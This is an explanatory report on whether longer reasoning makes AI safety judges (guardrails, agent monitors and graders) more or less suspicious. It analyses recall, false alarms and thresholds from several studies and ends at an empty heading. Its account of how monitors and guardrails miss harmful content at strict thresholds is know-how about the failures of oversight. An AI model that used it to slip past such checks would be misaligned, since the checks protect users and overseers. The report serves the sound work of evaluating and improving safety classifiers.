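# Does More Test-Time Compute Make AI Safety Judges More Suspicious?

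## What safety judges decide and how suspicion is measured

A safety judge is an AI model that decides whether a text or an action is harmful. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents depend on such judges because these systems produce far more than people could read. The traditional kind is a classifier, which labels a text in one step. Many newer judges are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their operators can often make them reason for longer. Whether the extra reasoning makes a judge more suspicious depends on what "more suspicious" means. The term has at least three meanings, and a judge can become more suspicious in one sense while becoming less so in another.

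### Guardrails, monitors and graders

A guardrail screens the prompts that users send to another model, or the answers that come back. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model takes a written policy and the content to classify, then produces a chain of thought (its reasoning text) followed by a decision under that policy. A gaming forum could give it a policy on posts about cheating and start screening the same day. A traditional classifier learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples instead of reading the policy, so it has to be retrained when a rule is added.

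A monitor reads what an AI agent did, and sometimes the agent's reasoning, to look for misbehaviour. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set up a similar task with much lower stakes. Five language models each checked an assistant's restaurant recommendation against customer reviews, then accepted or rejected it. In most conditions, the models also saw a list of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken.

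A grader scores models' behaviour in safety tests, so its verdicts become data. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sort more than two million answers into classes such as refusal, compliance and clarification, without seeing the prompts. A grader can also return a number, such as the 0 to 10 score for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The same paper uses gpt-oss-safeguard to label individual sentences of a model's reasoning, so one model can be used for more than one of these roles.

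All of these judges make two kinds of error. A false alarm is harmless material that the judge flags, and a miss is harmful material that it passes. Recall is the share of harmful material that the judge flags. The consequences of an error depend on the judge's job. A false alarm from a guardrail blocks a legitimate user, one from a monitor sends good work back to the people the monitor was supposed to relieve, and one from a grader distorts a published result.

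### Ways to make a judge think longer

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, rather than during training. The simplest form is chain of thought, where the judge is prompted or trained to reason in writing before it answers.

Some models reason by default, but an operator can turn this off. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did so by starting the model's output with an empty thinking section, so the model went straight to its verdict. They then measured the probability it assigned to "Safe" and to "Unsafe" as the next word, which gives a score as well as a label.

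Effort levels and token budgets control how much a model reasons. An effort level, such as low, medium or high, is a request to reason less or more, and a model set to "high" may still write very little about an easy case. A token budget caps the length of the reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and may cut the reasoning off before it is finished.

Repeated sampling means running the same judge several times on one item and combining the verdicts, for instance by majority vote. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) also covers self-correction, where a model revises its own work, and tree search, where it explores branching lines of reasoning.

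These methods measure different things. Turning thinking on or off compares some reasoning with none, while a sweep over effort levels compares more reasoning with less. The results could differ, since a judge could easily gain from its first hundred tokens of reasoning and lose from the next thousand. Repeated sampling mostly averages out random variation between runs, and needn't deepen the reasoning. All of these methods cost money. OpenAI says safety reasoning took up to 16% of compute in some of its recent launches, and it uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that gets slower reasoning.

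### Three meanings of "more suspicious"

A judge that returns a score needs a threshold above which it flags an item. Chegini and colleagues use 0.5 as the default. Lowering the threshold is one way to make the judge more suspicious. It then flags more items of every kind, so recall and false alarms both rise.

People who call a judge oversuspicious usually mean only that it flags too much harmless material. This can happen because its threshold is low or because it has become worse at telling harmful material from harmless. In the second case, false alarms can rise while recall falls, and raising the threshold won't fix the problem.

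The last meaning of suspicion is that a judge gives higher harm scores, with more confidence. This may not change the verdict, since a prompt that goes from 0.6 to 0.99 was already over the threshold. But the change may also be large enough to reverse the verdict, as in one example from Chegini and colleagues, where a harmless prompt started at a 9% probability of "unsafe" and reached 99% as the reasoning went on. When scores pile up near 0 and 1 like this, which is called polarisation, errors look as certain as correct verdicts.

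Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can't distinguish these cases. On a test set that is half harmful, a judge with recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 is 85% accurate and flags 55% of the set. A judge with recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 is also 85% accurate but flags 45%.

F1, the other common metric, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. On this test set, the judge that flags more readily has the higher F1, 0.86 to 0.84. If only one item in ten were harmful, it would have the lower F1, 0.49 to 0.59, even though neither judge had changed. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the F1 formula leaving out the harmless items that a judge correctly passes. Neither metric measures a judge's confidence.

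### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to deal with the same problem. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes each item as producing some amount of internal evidence. Harmful items produce more on average, but the bell curves for harmful and harmless items overlap. The decision-maker sets a criterion and says "yes" to any item whose evidence exceeds it. The position of the criterion is independent of the distance between the curves. Jury instructions about reasonable doubt, for example, change how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they can tell the guilty from the innocent.

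Two numbers capture this:

d' = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure d' gives discrimination: 0 means that the judge can't tell harmful from harmless, and higher is better. The measure c gives the position of the line. At 0 the judge leans neither way, and a lower c means more suspicion. (Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values. A common remedy adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items in each class.)

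An invented example shows how recall alone can make reasoning look harmful even when it improves discrimination. Without reasoning, a judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d' is 2.12 and c is −0.22. With reasoning, recall drops to 0.85 and the false-alarm rate to 0.08, so d' rises to 2.44 and c to +0.18. The judge now discriminates better but is more lenient, and an operator can undo the leniency by lowering the threshold. On the bell-curve assumptions, this would bring recall back to 0.90 with a false-alarm rate of about 0.12, still well under 0.20.

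A language model's line can move more or less independently of d'. Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the formulas for d' and c to the refusals of 13 models, counting a refusal as a flag. They varied the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusing unsafe requests first and 0.55 with prompts that put direct answers first, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. The prompts also affected d', but more weakly and in a direction that varied by model.

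The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much accuracy can hide. As the assistant's account of its own checking grew more detailed, the overseers' pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, which looks like a loss of skill. Yet d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while c slid from −0.94 to −1.58 and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The overseers had become harder to satisfy. (What varied there was the text in front of the judge. The length of its own reasoning is a separate matter.)

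Discrimination and criterion don't separate cleanly, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations that should have moved only the criterion, but d' also changed, by 0.14 on average and reliably in 28 of 72 comparisons. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that temperature, the setting for randomness in a model's word choice, moved both discrimination and criterion. Reasoning, like temperature, changes the answer the model writes, so there is little reason to expect reasoning to shift only the criterion.

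d' is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption "particularly suspect", and testing it requires graded scores rather than a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. If two judges with different thresholds have d' values of 2.12 and 2.44, the gap is therefore weaker evidence of a difference in sensitivity than the two decimal places suggest.

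### When harm is rare

Harmful items often make up a large share of a test set but usually a small share of real traffic, which changes what a false-alarm rate means in practice. Axelsson (1999) made this point in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. When the target is rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. Here is how the invented judge performs on 100,000 items, of which 1% are harmful.

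| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.44 |
| c | −0.22 | +0.18 |
| Correct flags (of 1,000 harmful items) | 900 | 850 |
| Misses | 100 | 150 |
| False alarms (of 99,000 harmless items) | 19,800 | 7,920 |
| Precision | about 4% | about 10% |

Nine out of ten items that even the better version flags are harmless. Reasoning prevents 11,880 false alarms but misses 50 more harmful items, which is a good trade unless one miss is as bad as about 240 false alarms. That surely isn't true of spam, but it might be true of instructions for building a biological weapon.

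Telling a judge that harm is rare may not make it adjust enough. *Represented but misread* tested base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, by changing the stated share of one class from 20% to 80%. An ideal observer would have shifted its log-odds by 2.77. The base models shifted theirs by between 6% and 51% of that.

Youden's J, another common measure, is recall minus the false-alarm rate. The invented judge has a J of 0.70 without reasoning and 0.77 with it. Collot and colleagues recommend J for choosing graders because, when two models misbehave at different rates, the difference a grader measures equals the true difference multiplied by the grader's J. A grader with a J of 0.5 therefore measures half the true difference.

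J is less suitable for studying suspicion because it mixes discrimination with the threshold, as Stanislaw and Todorov warn. In one case from Collot and colleagues, two judges screened 1,000 items, 8.3% of them violations. Judge A had recall of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, while Judge B had 0.57 and 0.08. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on J, by 0.61 to 0.49. The same counts give A and B similar discrimination (d' of about 1.8 and 1.6) but different thresholds (c of about 0.2 and 0.6). Most of the gap in J therefore comes from B's higher threshold, which its operator could lower.

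Recall at 1% false alarms is based on how many false alarms users will tolerate. The researcher raises the threshold until the judge flags at most 1% of harmless material, then measures the share of harmful material it still catches. The bell-curve formula gives the invented judge a recall of about 42% without reasoning and 55% with it. Real scores may not follow the formula, and Chegini and colleagues found that judges had lower recall at this setting when they reasoned, despite higher accuracy. Polarisation may explain this, because no threshold can separate mistaken verdicts from correct ones if both score 0.99.

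### What reasoning might do

The optimistic view is that reasoning helps a judge use context. "How do I kill a Python process?" looks violent to a judge that reacts to single words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes how guardrails raise false alarms in this way, by focusing on harmful-sounding terms and ignoring the surrounding text. A few sentences of reasoning should be enough to establish that the question is about a computer program. The same reasoning could also expose a harmful request in innocent wording. OpenAI reports that its approach does especially well in nuanced domains and on new kinds of harm, but that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. If the optimistic view is right, d' rises, and false alarms fall without a matching loss of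 recall.

A more pessimistic view is that reasoning leads judges to invent harms. Nearly any information could help someone do damage, and a judge that keeps looking for a harmful use will tend to find one. The prompt that rose from 9% to 99% fits this view, although one example can't show how common this is. Some overseers in the restaurant experiment similarly rejected correct recommendations because no review confirmed every criterion. On this view, c falls and false alarms rise, but the judge catches few additional harmful cases.

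Alternatively, the reasoning may have little effect on the verdict because the judge has settled on it before the reasoning starts. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such reasoning post-hoc and the answer "pre-committed". Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, had a guardrail regenerate its reasoning and found that the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could in some cases read a model's decision from its internal activity before it had produced any reasoning tokens, but the decision was whether to call a software tool, which is a rather different task from judging harm.

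There is also evidence that a model's reasoning influences its decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that models varied much less in whether they refused when a particular piece of reasoning was held fixed. If reasoning only justifies a first impression, verdicts should barely change, so d' and c should barely change either, though the scores may still drift towards the extremes.

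Reasoning could have all of these effects on the same judge. It might lead the judge to clear the Python question, wrongly flag somebody's chemistry homework as a threat, and write three paragraphs supporting a verdict on an open death threat that it would have reached anyway. An unchanged false-alarm rate could therefore mean that reasoning changed no verdicts on harmless items, or that it cleared some and flagged about as many others. Only comparing the verdicts item by item can distinguish these two cases.

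## Switching reasoning on and off in the same judge

The most direct way to test how reasoning affects a safety judge is to run the same model on the same items with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues at Apple did this with nine safety judges. At the default threshold, reasoning made judges more lenient about harm in the two cases with published item counts. At a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms, all nine judges caught less harm on average when they reasoned.

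### How the experiment worked

Five of the judges were ordinary language models, which answer directly unless prompted to reason: Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters (1B and 8B), and Qwen2.5 with 7B, 14B and 32B. The researchers wrote two prompts for these models, one for only a label ("Safe" or "Unsafe") and one for reasoning followed by the label. Three more judges, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which reason by default. The researchers used the empty thinking section to switch off reasoning in these models. The ninth judge was a guardrail that the researchers made by training Llama-8B on GuardReasoner, a dataset of about 128,000 examples that pair safety labels with written reasoning.

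All nine judges took the same nine tests. Four contain prompts sent to chatbots (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and the prompts in WildGuardTest). The other five contain chatbots' answers (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the answers in WildGuardTest). The published counts add up to 14,022 items, 5,548 of them harmful.

The researchers read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" either right after the prompt or after the reasoning ended, and rescaled them to sum to 1. The strict threshold depends on these scores, because labels alone can't be ranked.

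The team also ran a second task, hallucination detection, in which the judge decides whether a passage of text supports an AI's answer. A false alarm in this task means the judge flags a supported answer as unsupported. The task is a useful comparison because reasoning sometimes has the opposite effect, though it isn't a safety task in the same sense.

### Verdicts at the default threshold

For Llama-8B and Qwen-14B, Chegini and colleagues reported how many verdicts changed and in which direction. Without reasoning, Llama-8B flagged 1,095 harmless items. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of those but flagged 63 harmless items it had passed before, so its false-alarm rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3%.

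Reasoning also shifted verdicts on harmful items toward "safe", which made those verdicts less accurate. With reasoning on, Llama-8B missed 998 harmful items it had caught with reasoning off, and caught only 45 it had missed, so its miss rate rose from 30.5% to 47.7%. The researchers use these counts to illustrate how reasoning raises accuracy, but Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. Qwen-14B avoided 808 false alarms but had 454 extra misses, and its accuracy rose from 79.4% to 81.9%.

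The table shows the error rates calculated from the counts, along with d' (discrimination) and c (the decision threshold; higher is more lenient).

| Judge and task | False alarms, off → on | Misses, off → on | d', off → on | c, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, harm | 12.9% → 5.3% | 30.5% → 47.7% | 1.64 → 1.67 | 0.31 → 0.78 |
| Qwen-14B, harm | 20.8% → 11.3% | 20.1% → 28.3% | 1.65 → 1.79 | −0.01 → 0.32 |
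| Llama-8B, unsupported answers | 2.8% → 14.7% | 65.1% → 40.1% | 1.52 → 1.30 | 1.15 → 0.40 |
| Qwen-14B, unsupported answers | 20.9% → 16.2% | 21.6% → 23.5% | 1.60 → 1.71 | 0.01 → 0.13 |

On harm, d' barely moved for Llama-8B and rose slightly for Qwen-14B, while c rose substantially for both, so reasoning mostly made these judges less likely to flag items. Llama-8B changed its verdict on 13% of the items and Qwen-14B on 10%. In both models, about 94% of the changes were from "Unsafe" to "Safe".

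With reasoning switched on, Llama-8B flagged 63 of the 7,379 harmless items it had passed without reasoning, or fewer than one in a hundred. It made the opposite error far more often, dropping about a quarter of its correct flags. These counts don't fit well with the worry that reasoning makes a judge see harm where there is none.

If 1% of 100,000 items were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, Llama-8B would raise about 7,500 fewer false alarms with reasoning than without it, but would miss about 170 more harmful items. That is roughly 44 fewer false alarms for each additional miss.

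Some of the leniency may come from the prompts. The prompt that asked for reasoning included a sample explanation for each label, while the direct prompt had none. The sample for the unsafe label was "requests instructions for illegal or harmful activities". A judge that treated this as a definition would label hate speech and sexual content as safe, though OpenAI Moderation counts both as harmful. Neither prompt included a policy that defined harm, so the judges had little else to guide them. Because Llama-8B and Qwen-14B both received these prompts, the counts can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the sample explanations.

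The hallucination results show that leniency isn't a general effect of reasoning either. Reasoning made Llama-8B much more likely to flag answers as unsupported. Of the verdicts it changed, 98% went from pass to flag, and its false-alarm rate rose about fivefold. Without reasoning, it had passed nearly two-thirds of the unsupported answers. Its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 73.1% even though d' fell, because its threshold for flagging had started out so lenient.

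### What the other judges' error rates show

For two more judges, the published figures give both error rates at the default threshold, but only with reasoning on. The trained guardrail had a false-alarm rate of 15.3% and a miss rate of 23.1%, while QwQ-32B had 17.3% and 20.8%. In the conference version of the paper, Chegini and colleagues conclude from figures like these that reasoning models reach high accuracy "by over-flagging safe or faithful content". A false-alarm rate of 15% is high for a guardrail, but without the rate for the same judge with reasoning off, we can't tell whether reasoning caused the over-flagging. On harm, the two judges with complete counts over-flagged less with reasoning on.

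Some of the missing rates can be calculated from the guardrail's accuracy. About 31% of OpenAI Moderation is harmful, so a judge that flagged nothing would be 69% accurate. Without reasoning, the guardrail was only 66.6% accurate at its default threshold, even though a better threshold would have caught 75% of the harm with 5% false alarms. The default threshold must therefore have been much too low. Its false-alarm rate there works out to between 37% and 49%, compared with 24.8% when it reasoned.

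Reasoning had the opposite effect on HarmBench and XSTest. Without reasoning, the guardrail's accuracy on HarmBench was 83.4%, so it can't have flagged more than about 30% of the harmless answers. With reasoning, it flagged 44.1% of them. On XSTest, the same calculation gives at most about 5% without reasoning, compared with 17.9% with it. So reasoning made the same guardrail less suspicious on a set of user prompts and more suspicious on two sets of chatbot answers, a difference that an average over all nine tests would hide.

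### When only 1% of harmless material may be flagged

A guardrail that flags 5% or 15% of harmless messages would be unusable in many products, so Chegini and colleagues also measured recall at 1% false alarms, setting the threshold separately for each test set. The next table shows averages over the nine safety tests, weighted by test size. AUROC, which takes all thresholds into account, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

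| Safety judge | Accuracy, off → on | AUROC, off → on | Recall at 1% false alarms, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 0.80 → 0.73 | 21.7% → 3.6% |
| Llama-8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 0.88 → 0.85 | 31.8% → 29.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 33.5% → 21.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 0.89 → 0.89 | 32.6% → 30.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 0.88 → 0.88 | 36.1% → 24.1% |
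| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 0.87 → 0.86 | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 0.89 → 0.88 | 39.8% → 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9% → 80.2% | 0.89 → 0.88 | 39.9% → 22.3% |
| Llama-8B trained as a guardrail | 76.9% → 80.6% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 40.0% → 13.8% |

Turning reasoning on raised accuracy in seven of the nine judges, usually by less than three points, but lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate in all nine. Recall fell most for the trained guardrail, from 40.0% to 13.8%. The drops of about two points for Llama-8B and Qwen-14B may be noise, since the tables give no error bars.

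Results on individual tests are less uniform than the averages. The researchers' tables show ten exceptions to the drop in recall at this threshold among the 81 pairings of a safety judge with a test, although they describe recall as consistently lower with reasoning across all models and datasets. Four of the exceptions involve Llama-8B, which caught 54.6% of the harmful content on the WildGuardTest prompts with reasoning and 49.7% without.

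Llama-8B more than halved its false alarms at the default threshold but did no better here, because results at a strict threshold depend on how high the remaining false alarms score, as well as on how many there are. For example, a hypothetical judge might score 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful items. Without reasoning, it scores 130 harmless items above 0.5, but only ten of them above 0.9. It also scores 320 harmful items above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 therefore gives 1% false alarms and 32% recall.

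With reasoning, only 50 harmless items score above 0.5, but 40 of them score above 0.99, along with 500 harmful items. The operator has to remove 30 of these 40 false alarms, and can only do so by raising the threshold to somewhere between 0.99 and 1. If the items in that range are in more or less random order, this also removes three-quarters of the harmful ones. Recall drops to 12.5%, even though at a threshold of 0.5 the judge made fewer than half as many false alarms with reasoning as without it.

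Something close to this happened to the trained guardrail on XSTest. With reasoning, it caught 97.4% of the harmful answers at the default threshold but none when false alarms were limited to 1%. At that same limit, the model without reasoning caught 78.2%. The researchers' plots fit the explanation, since the scores are much more polarised with reasoning on.

The gap shrinks when the limit on false alarms is looser. At 5% false alarms, the guardrail's recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. At 15%, the researchers report results only for the five ordinary models. Qwen-32B's recall was 78.1% with or without reasoning, and the larger Llama model's was about a point lower with reasoning. The researchers write in their summary that reasoning does better than no reasoning when more false alarms are acceptable. That is true for hallucination detection, but on the safety tests none of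 the five ordinary models had higher average recall with reasoning at any reported limit.

The AUROC column suggests the same thing. AUROC was lower with reasoning in seven of the nine safety judges and practically unchanged in the other two. For the guardrail in particular, the accuracy gain from reasoning seems to come from a better-placed default threshold. Operators who can see the scores could get much of that gain with reasoning off by moving the threshold, but those who see only labels can't do this and may be better off with reasoning on.

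### Document checking and the CovidQA exception

Reasoning also lowered every model's average recall at 1% false alarms in hallucination detection. QwQ-32B's recall fell from 51.8% to 39.2%. Recall for Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect unsupported answers by reasoning, fell from 46.5% to 35.4%, although its accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.0%. Reasoning often improved accuracy more on this task than on harm detection, perhaps because a judge can check an answer against a passage step by step.

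CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 with source passages, is the clearest exception. At a 1% false-alarm rate, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues point to its very low false-alarm rate on this set, 2.4% at the default threshold. A judge that makes so few false alarms makes few confident ones, so the threshold doesn't have to rise as much to exclude them.

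That can't be the whole explanation. Lynx-8B also had a low false-alarm rate on CovidQA with reasoning (4.2%), yet its recall was lower with reasoning (57.4%) than without (68.8%). Five of the larger models without special training did better with reasoning on this set, while both Lynx models did worse. The CovidQA results do show that reasoning doesn't always harm a judge's performance at strict thresholds. The effect depends on whether reasoning removes nearly all the false alarms or leaves a few per cent of them with scores near 1.

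### Remedies

The researchers tried several ways to repair the scores. The easiest was to add a line to the prompt telling the judge to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least a given percentage certain. With a 90% threshold and reasoning on, recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think.

The instruction must have changed which items scored highest and done more than make the judge more cautious, because the researchers reset the threshold to allow 1% false alarms in every condition. It may have kept the reasoning from turning a faint suspicion about a harmless prompt into near-certainty. Judges without reasoning gained less from the instruction but still did better overall on the four test sets in this experiment.

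Asking for both sides of the argument helped less. Chegini and colleagues had Llama-8B list reasons why a text might be safe and reasons why it might be unsafe before deciding. On AegisSafetyTest, this raised its recall at a 1% false alarm rate from 15.9% to about 21%, depending slightly on the order of the arguments, compared with 44.0% without any reasoning. One-sided reasoning is therefore at most a small part of the problem for this model on this test.

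A judge can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which would help operators who can't see token probabilities. Reasoning improved these stated scores, raising QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% false alarms from 10.0% to 15.5%. But both results are poor, and recall was zero on several tests. Models tend to reuse a few round numbers, which leaves little room to fine-tune a threshold. Using token probabilities with the same prompt gave a recall of 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

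The best remedy was to run the judge in both modes and average the two scores. In hallucination detection, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate to 58.0%, higher than either mode alone. Accuracy was 86.0%, about the same as with reasoning on. On CovidQA, averaging reached 79.2%.

Averaging helped less on harm. The researchers report averaged scores for the five ordinary models, and in three of them recall at the strict threshold rose above the better single mode, by about one point at most. With averaging, Qwen-32B's recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning and 24.1% with it. Averaging therefore recovers most of the recall that reasoning loses at strict thresholds and usually keeps the accuracy gain, but it requires a second, much shorter run in addition to the full reasoning run.

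### Whether the comparison is fair

An empty thinking section may put a reasoning model in a state that was rare in its training. The trained guardrail has a similar problem, because all its training examples included reasoning. If unfamiliarity makes a judge worse, both comparisons are biased in favour of reasoning.

The guardrail's accuracy suggests that the off mode may look inaccurate partly because nobody trained the model to use it. Training lowered Llama-8B's accuracy without reasoning from 80.0% to 76.9% and raised its accuracy with reasoning from 77.7% to 80.6%. This makes the strict-threshold result more convincing, since the judges did better there in the supposedly unfamiliar mode. The ordinary models, for which direct answers are normal, showed the same pattern. Na also reports that a reasoning guardrail had lower recall at strict thresholds than a small classifier that had never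 learned to reason.

Another possible flaw is that the scores compare only the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe", which would be misleading if a judge was likely to write some other word. For Qwen-32B, however, the two labels together accounted for at least 95% of the probability in every test the researchers checked.

They also repeated part of the experiment with the labels in capitals and in lower case, and reasoning lowered recall each time. They describe the differences between formats as minimal, but that comparison leaves out the original format. On BeaverTails, Qwen-32B with reasoning had a recall of 8.9% with "Safe" and "Unsafe", 19.7% with the labels in capitals and 18.0% in lower case. Without reasoning, its recall stayed between 29% and 30.4%. QwQ-32B's average recall with reasoning also doubled, from 8.1% to 16.8%, when the prompt asked for a confidence number as well. Reasoning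 therefore seems to lower recall consistently, but the size of the drop depends on prompt details that ought not to matter.

Another limitation is that each score with reasoning comes from a single chain of thought. The score measures the judge's confidence given that chain, and a different chain might have led to a different score. The researchers didn't average over several chains, which would probably have produced less extreme scores, at least for items on which the chains disagree.

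The judges are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The safety judges have at most 32 billion parameters, and the ordinary ones wrote only short justifications, with the printed examples under a hundred tokens long. In one example, the judge's reasoning about the message "Hey, I have a query" concludes that it could be the start of a harmful request. A stronger model might not reason that badly, so the results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

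### Larger models with a thinking switch

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models, DeepSeek-v3.1 and GLM-4.5, whose thinking mode an operator can turn on or off. Both modes are part of the models' normal design, which largely answers the objection about unfamiliar states. The models had to read 1,400 texts and name every rule each one broke, from a list of twelve that included rules against insults, graphic violence and attacks on a religion. The texts included 420 harmless ones, and most of the harmful ones broke several rules.

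Both models did worse with thinking on. DeepSeek-v3.1 wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless texts without thinking and 6% with it, while the average share of violations it named in a harmful text fell from 86% to 63%. For GLM-4.5, false alarms rose from 4% to 8% and the share of violations named fell from 85% to 79%. False alarms and misses rose together in these two models, whereas they moved in opposite directions in Llama-8B and Qwen-14B. The joint rise looks more like a reduced ability to tell harmful texts from harmless ones than a shift in the threshold for flagging.

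The second of these measures, however, reflects how completely a judge names a text's violations, not whether it flags the text. If a comment is both sexist and insulting and the judge reports only the insult, it has named half the violations, but a moderation system would still have flagged the comment. Thinking may have made the models report only the most obvious violation without letting more harmful texts through.

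The false-alarm figures are easier to interpret, but they are based on few texts. An increase from 3% to 6% of 420 texts is about a dozen extra false alarms.

DeepSeek-v3.1 was also one of three models that labelled the test texts, and people decided only the cases where all three disagreed. If it labelled them without thinking, the labels would favour that mode. GLM-4.5 did no labelling, and the share of violations it named fell by six points, compared with 23 for DeepSeek. GLM-4.5's smaller drop is probably the better guide to the effect of thinking.

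Dong and colleagues suggest that the models overthink, drifting from the literal rules into unnecessary abstraction. This is a guess, since they didn't analyse the reasoning itself, and the results of their second task only partly fit it. In that task the judge had to apply the rules of a particular site, such as an esports chat where general insults are allowed. Thinking raised DeepSeek's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM's from 0.57 to 0.55. Reasoning may be more useful when the rules differ from what a model learned in training, but two models with opposite results aren't enough to show that. Thinking clearly slowed DeepSeek, which took 70 seconds per item with it on and under ten with it off.

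*CARO* (2026), which introduces a moderation model that reasons by analogy, also reports that general-purpose models moderate slightly worse with added reasoning. It suggests that irrelevant thoughts interfere with the decision. It compares the models by F1, so the decline could come from more false alarms, more misses or both.

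## Training the same guardrail with and without reasoning

A guardrail trained only with reasoning is at a disadvantage when an operator switches the reasoning off. Training two copies of the same base model avoids this problem. One copy learns to write its reasoning and then a label, while the other learns to write only the label. Both copies are trained on the same examples and schedule, and each is tested in the mode it was trained in.

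Any difference between the copies can still have two causes. Written reasoning may teach a model more about harm during training, and it may also help as test-time compute when the model answers. Some experiments separate the two and suggest that training accounts for a good part of the gain.

Most of the studies report only F1, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and F1 can stay the same while a guardrail becomes more suspicious. On a test set where half the examples are harmful, a guardrail with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate has an F1 of 84, and so does one with 90% recall and a 24% false alarm rate.

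### The case for reasoning guardrails

Two papers from early 2025 argued for training guardrails to reason. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued that guardrails trained only on labels perform worse than they could, can't explain their verdicts and struggle with harms outside their fixed categories. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with the correct labels and had it write reasoning that led to each label. (Chegini and colleagues used the same dataset for their trained guardrail.) They then trained Llama models of three sizes on this reasoning, with extra training on examples the models got right only some of the time.

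The 8B model averaged an F1 of 84.1 across prompts, answers and refusals, compared with 63.3 for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the same base model with different data. For a closer comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained their base models on the labels alone. At 1B, F1 was 74.7 without reasoning and 81.0 with it, and at 8B the gap was nearly 16 points.

However, the label-only scores look suspiciously low. They fell from 74.7 at 1B to 67.5 at 8B, although larger models usually do better. Much of the drop was in recognising refusals. An 8B model trained on the labels of one dataset scored 87.7 on that task, but adding three more datasets cut its score to 56.6. More examples of harm shouldn't make a model worse at recognising refusals, so something probably went wrong in the training. On harmful answers, reasoning added less than half a point at 1B and 8B, but more than 12 points at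 3B.

In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) borrowed the distinction between fast and slow thinking from psychology and argued that slow thinking makes guardrails more cautious. They trained Llama Guard 3 on conversations from BeaverTails, with explanations written by larger models. The resulting model's F1 averaged 74.8 over four test sets, compared with 72.3 for a copy trained only on labels. The gains came from ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set. Its F1 on BeaverTails was 1.4 points lower than the label-only copy's.

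ThinkGuard gives its label before its explanation, though, so the explanation can't affect the label, and the improvement has to come from training. Wen and colleagues also trained a version that explains first, as most reasoning guardrails do. That version was 78.1% accurate on BeaverTails, compared with 81.2% for ThinkGuard and 79.1% for the label-only copy. On this test set, learning from explanations helped only when the model gave its label first.

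### A gain from two test sets

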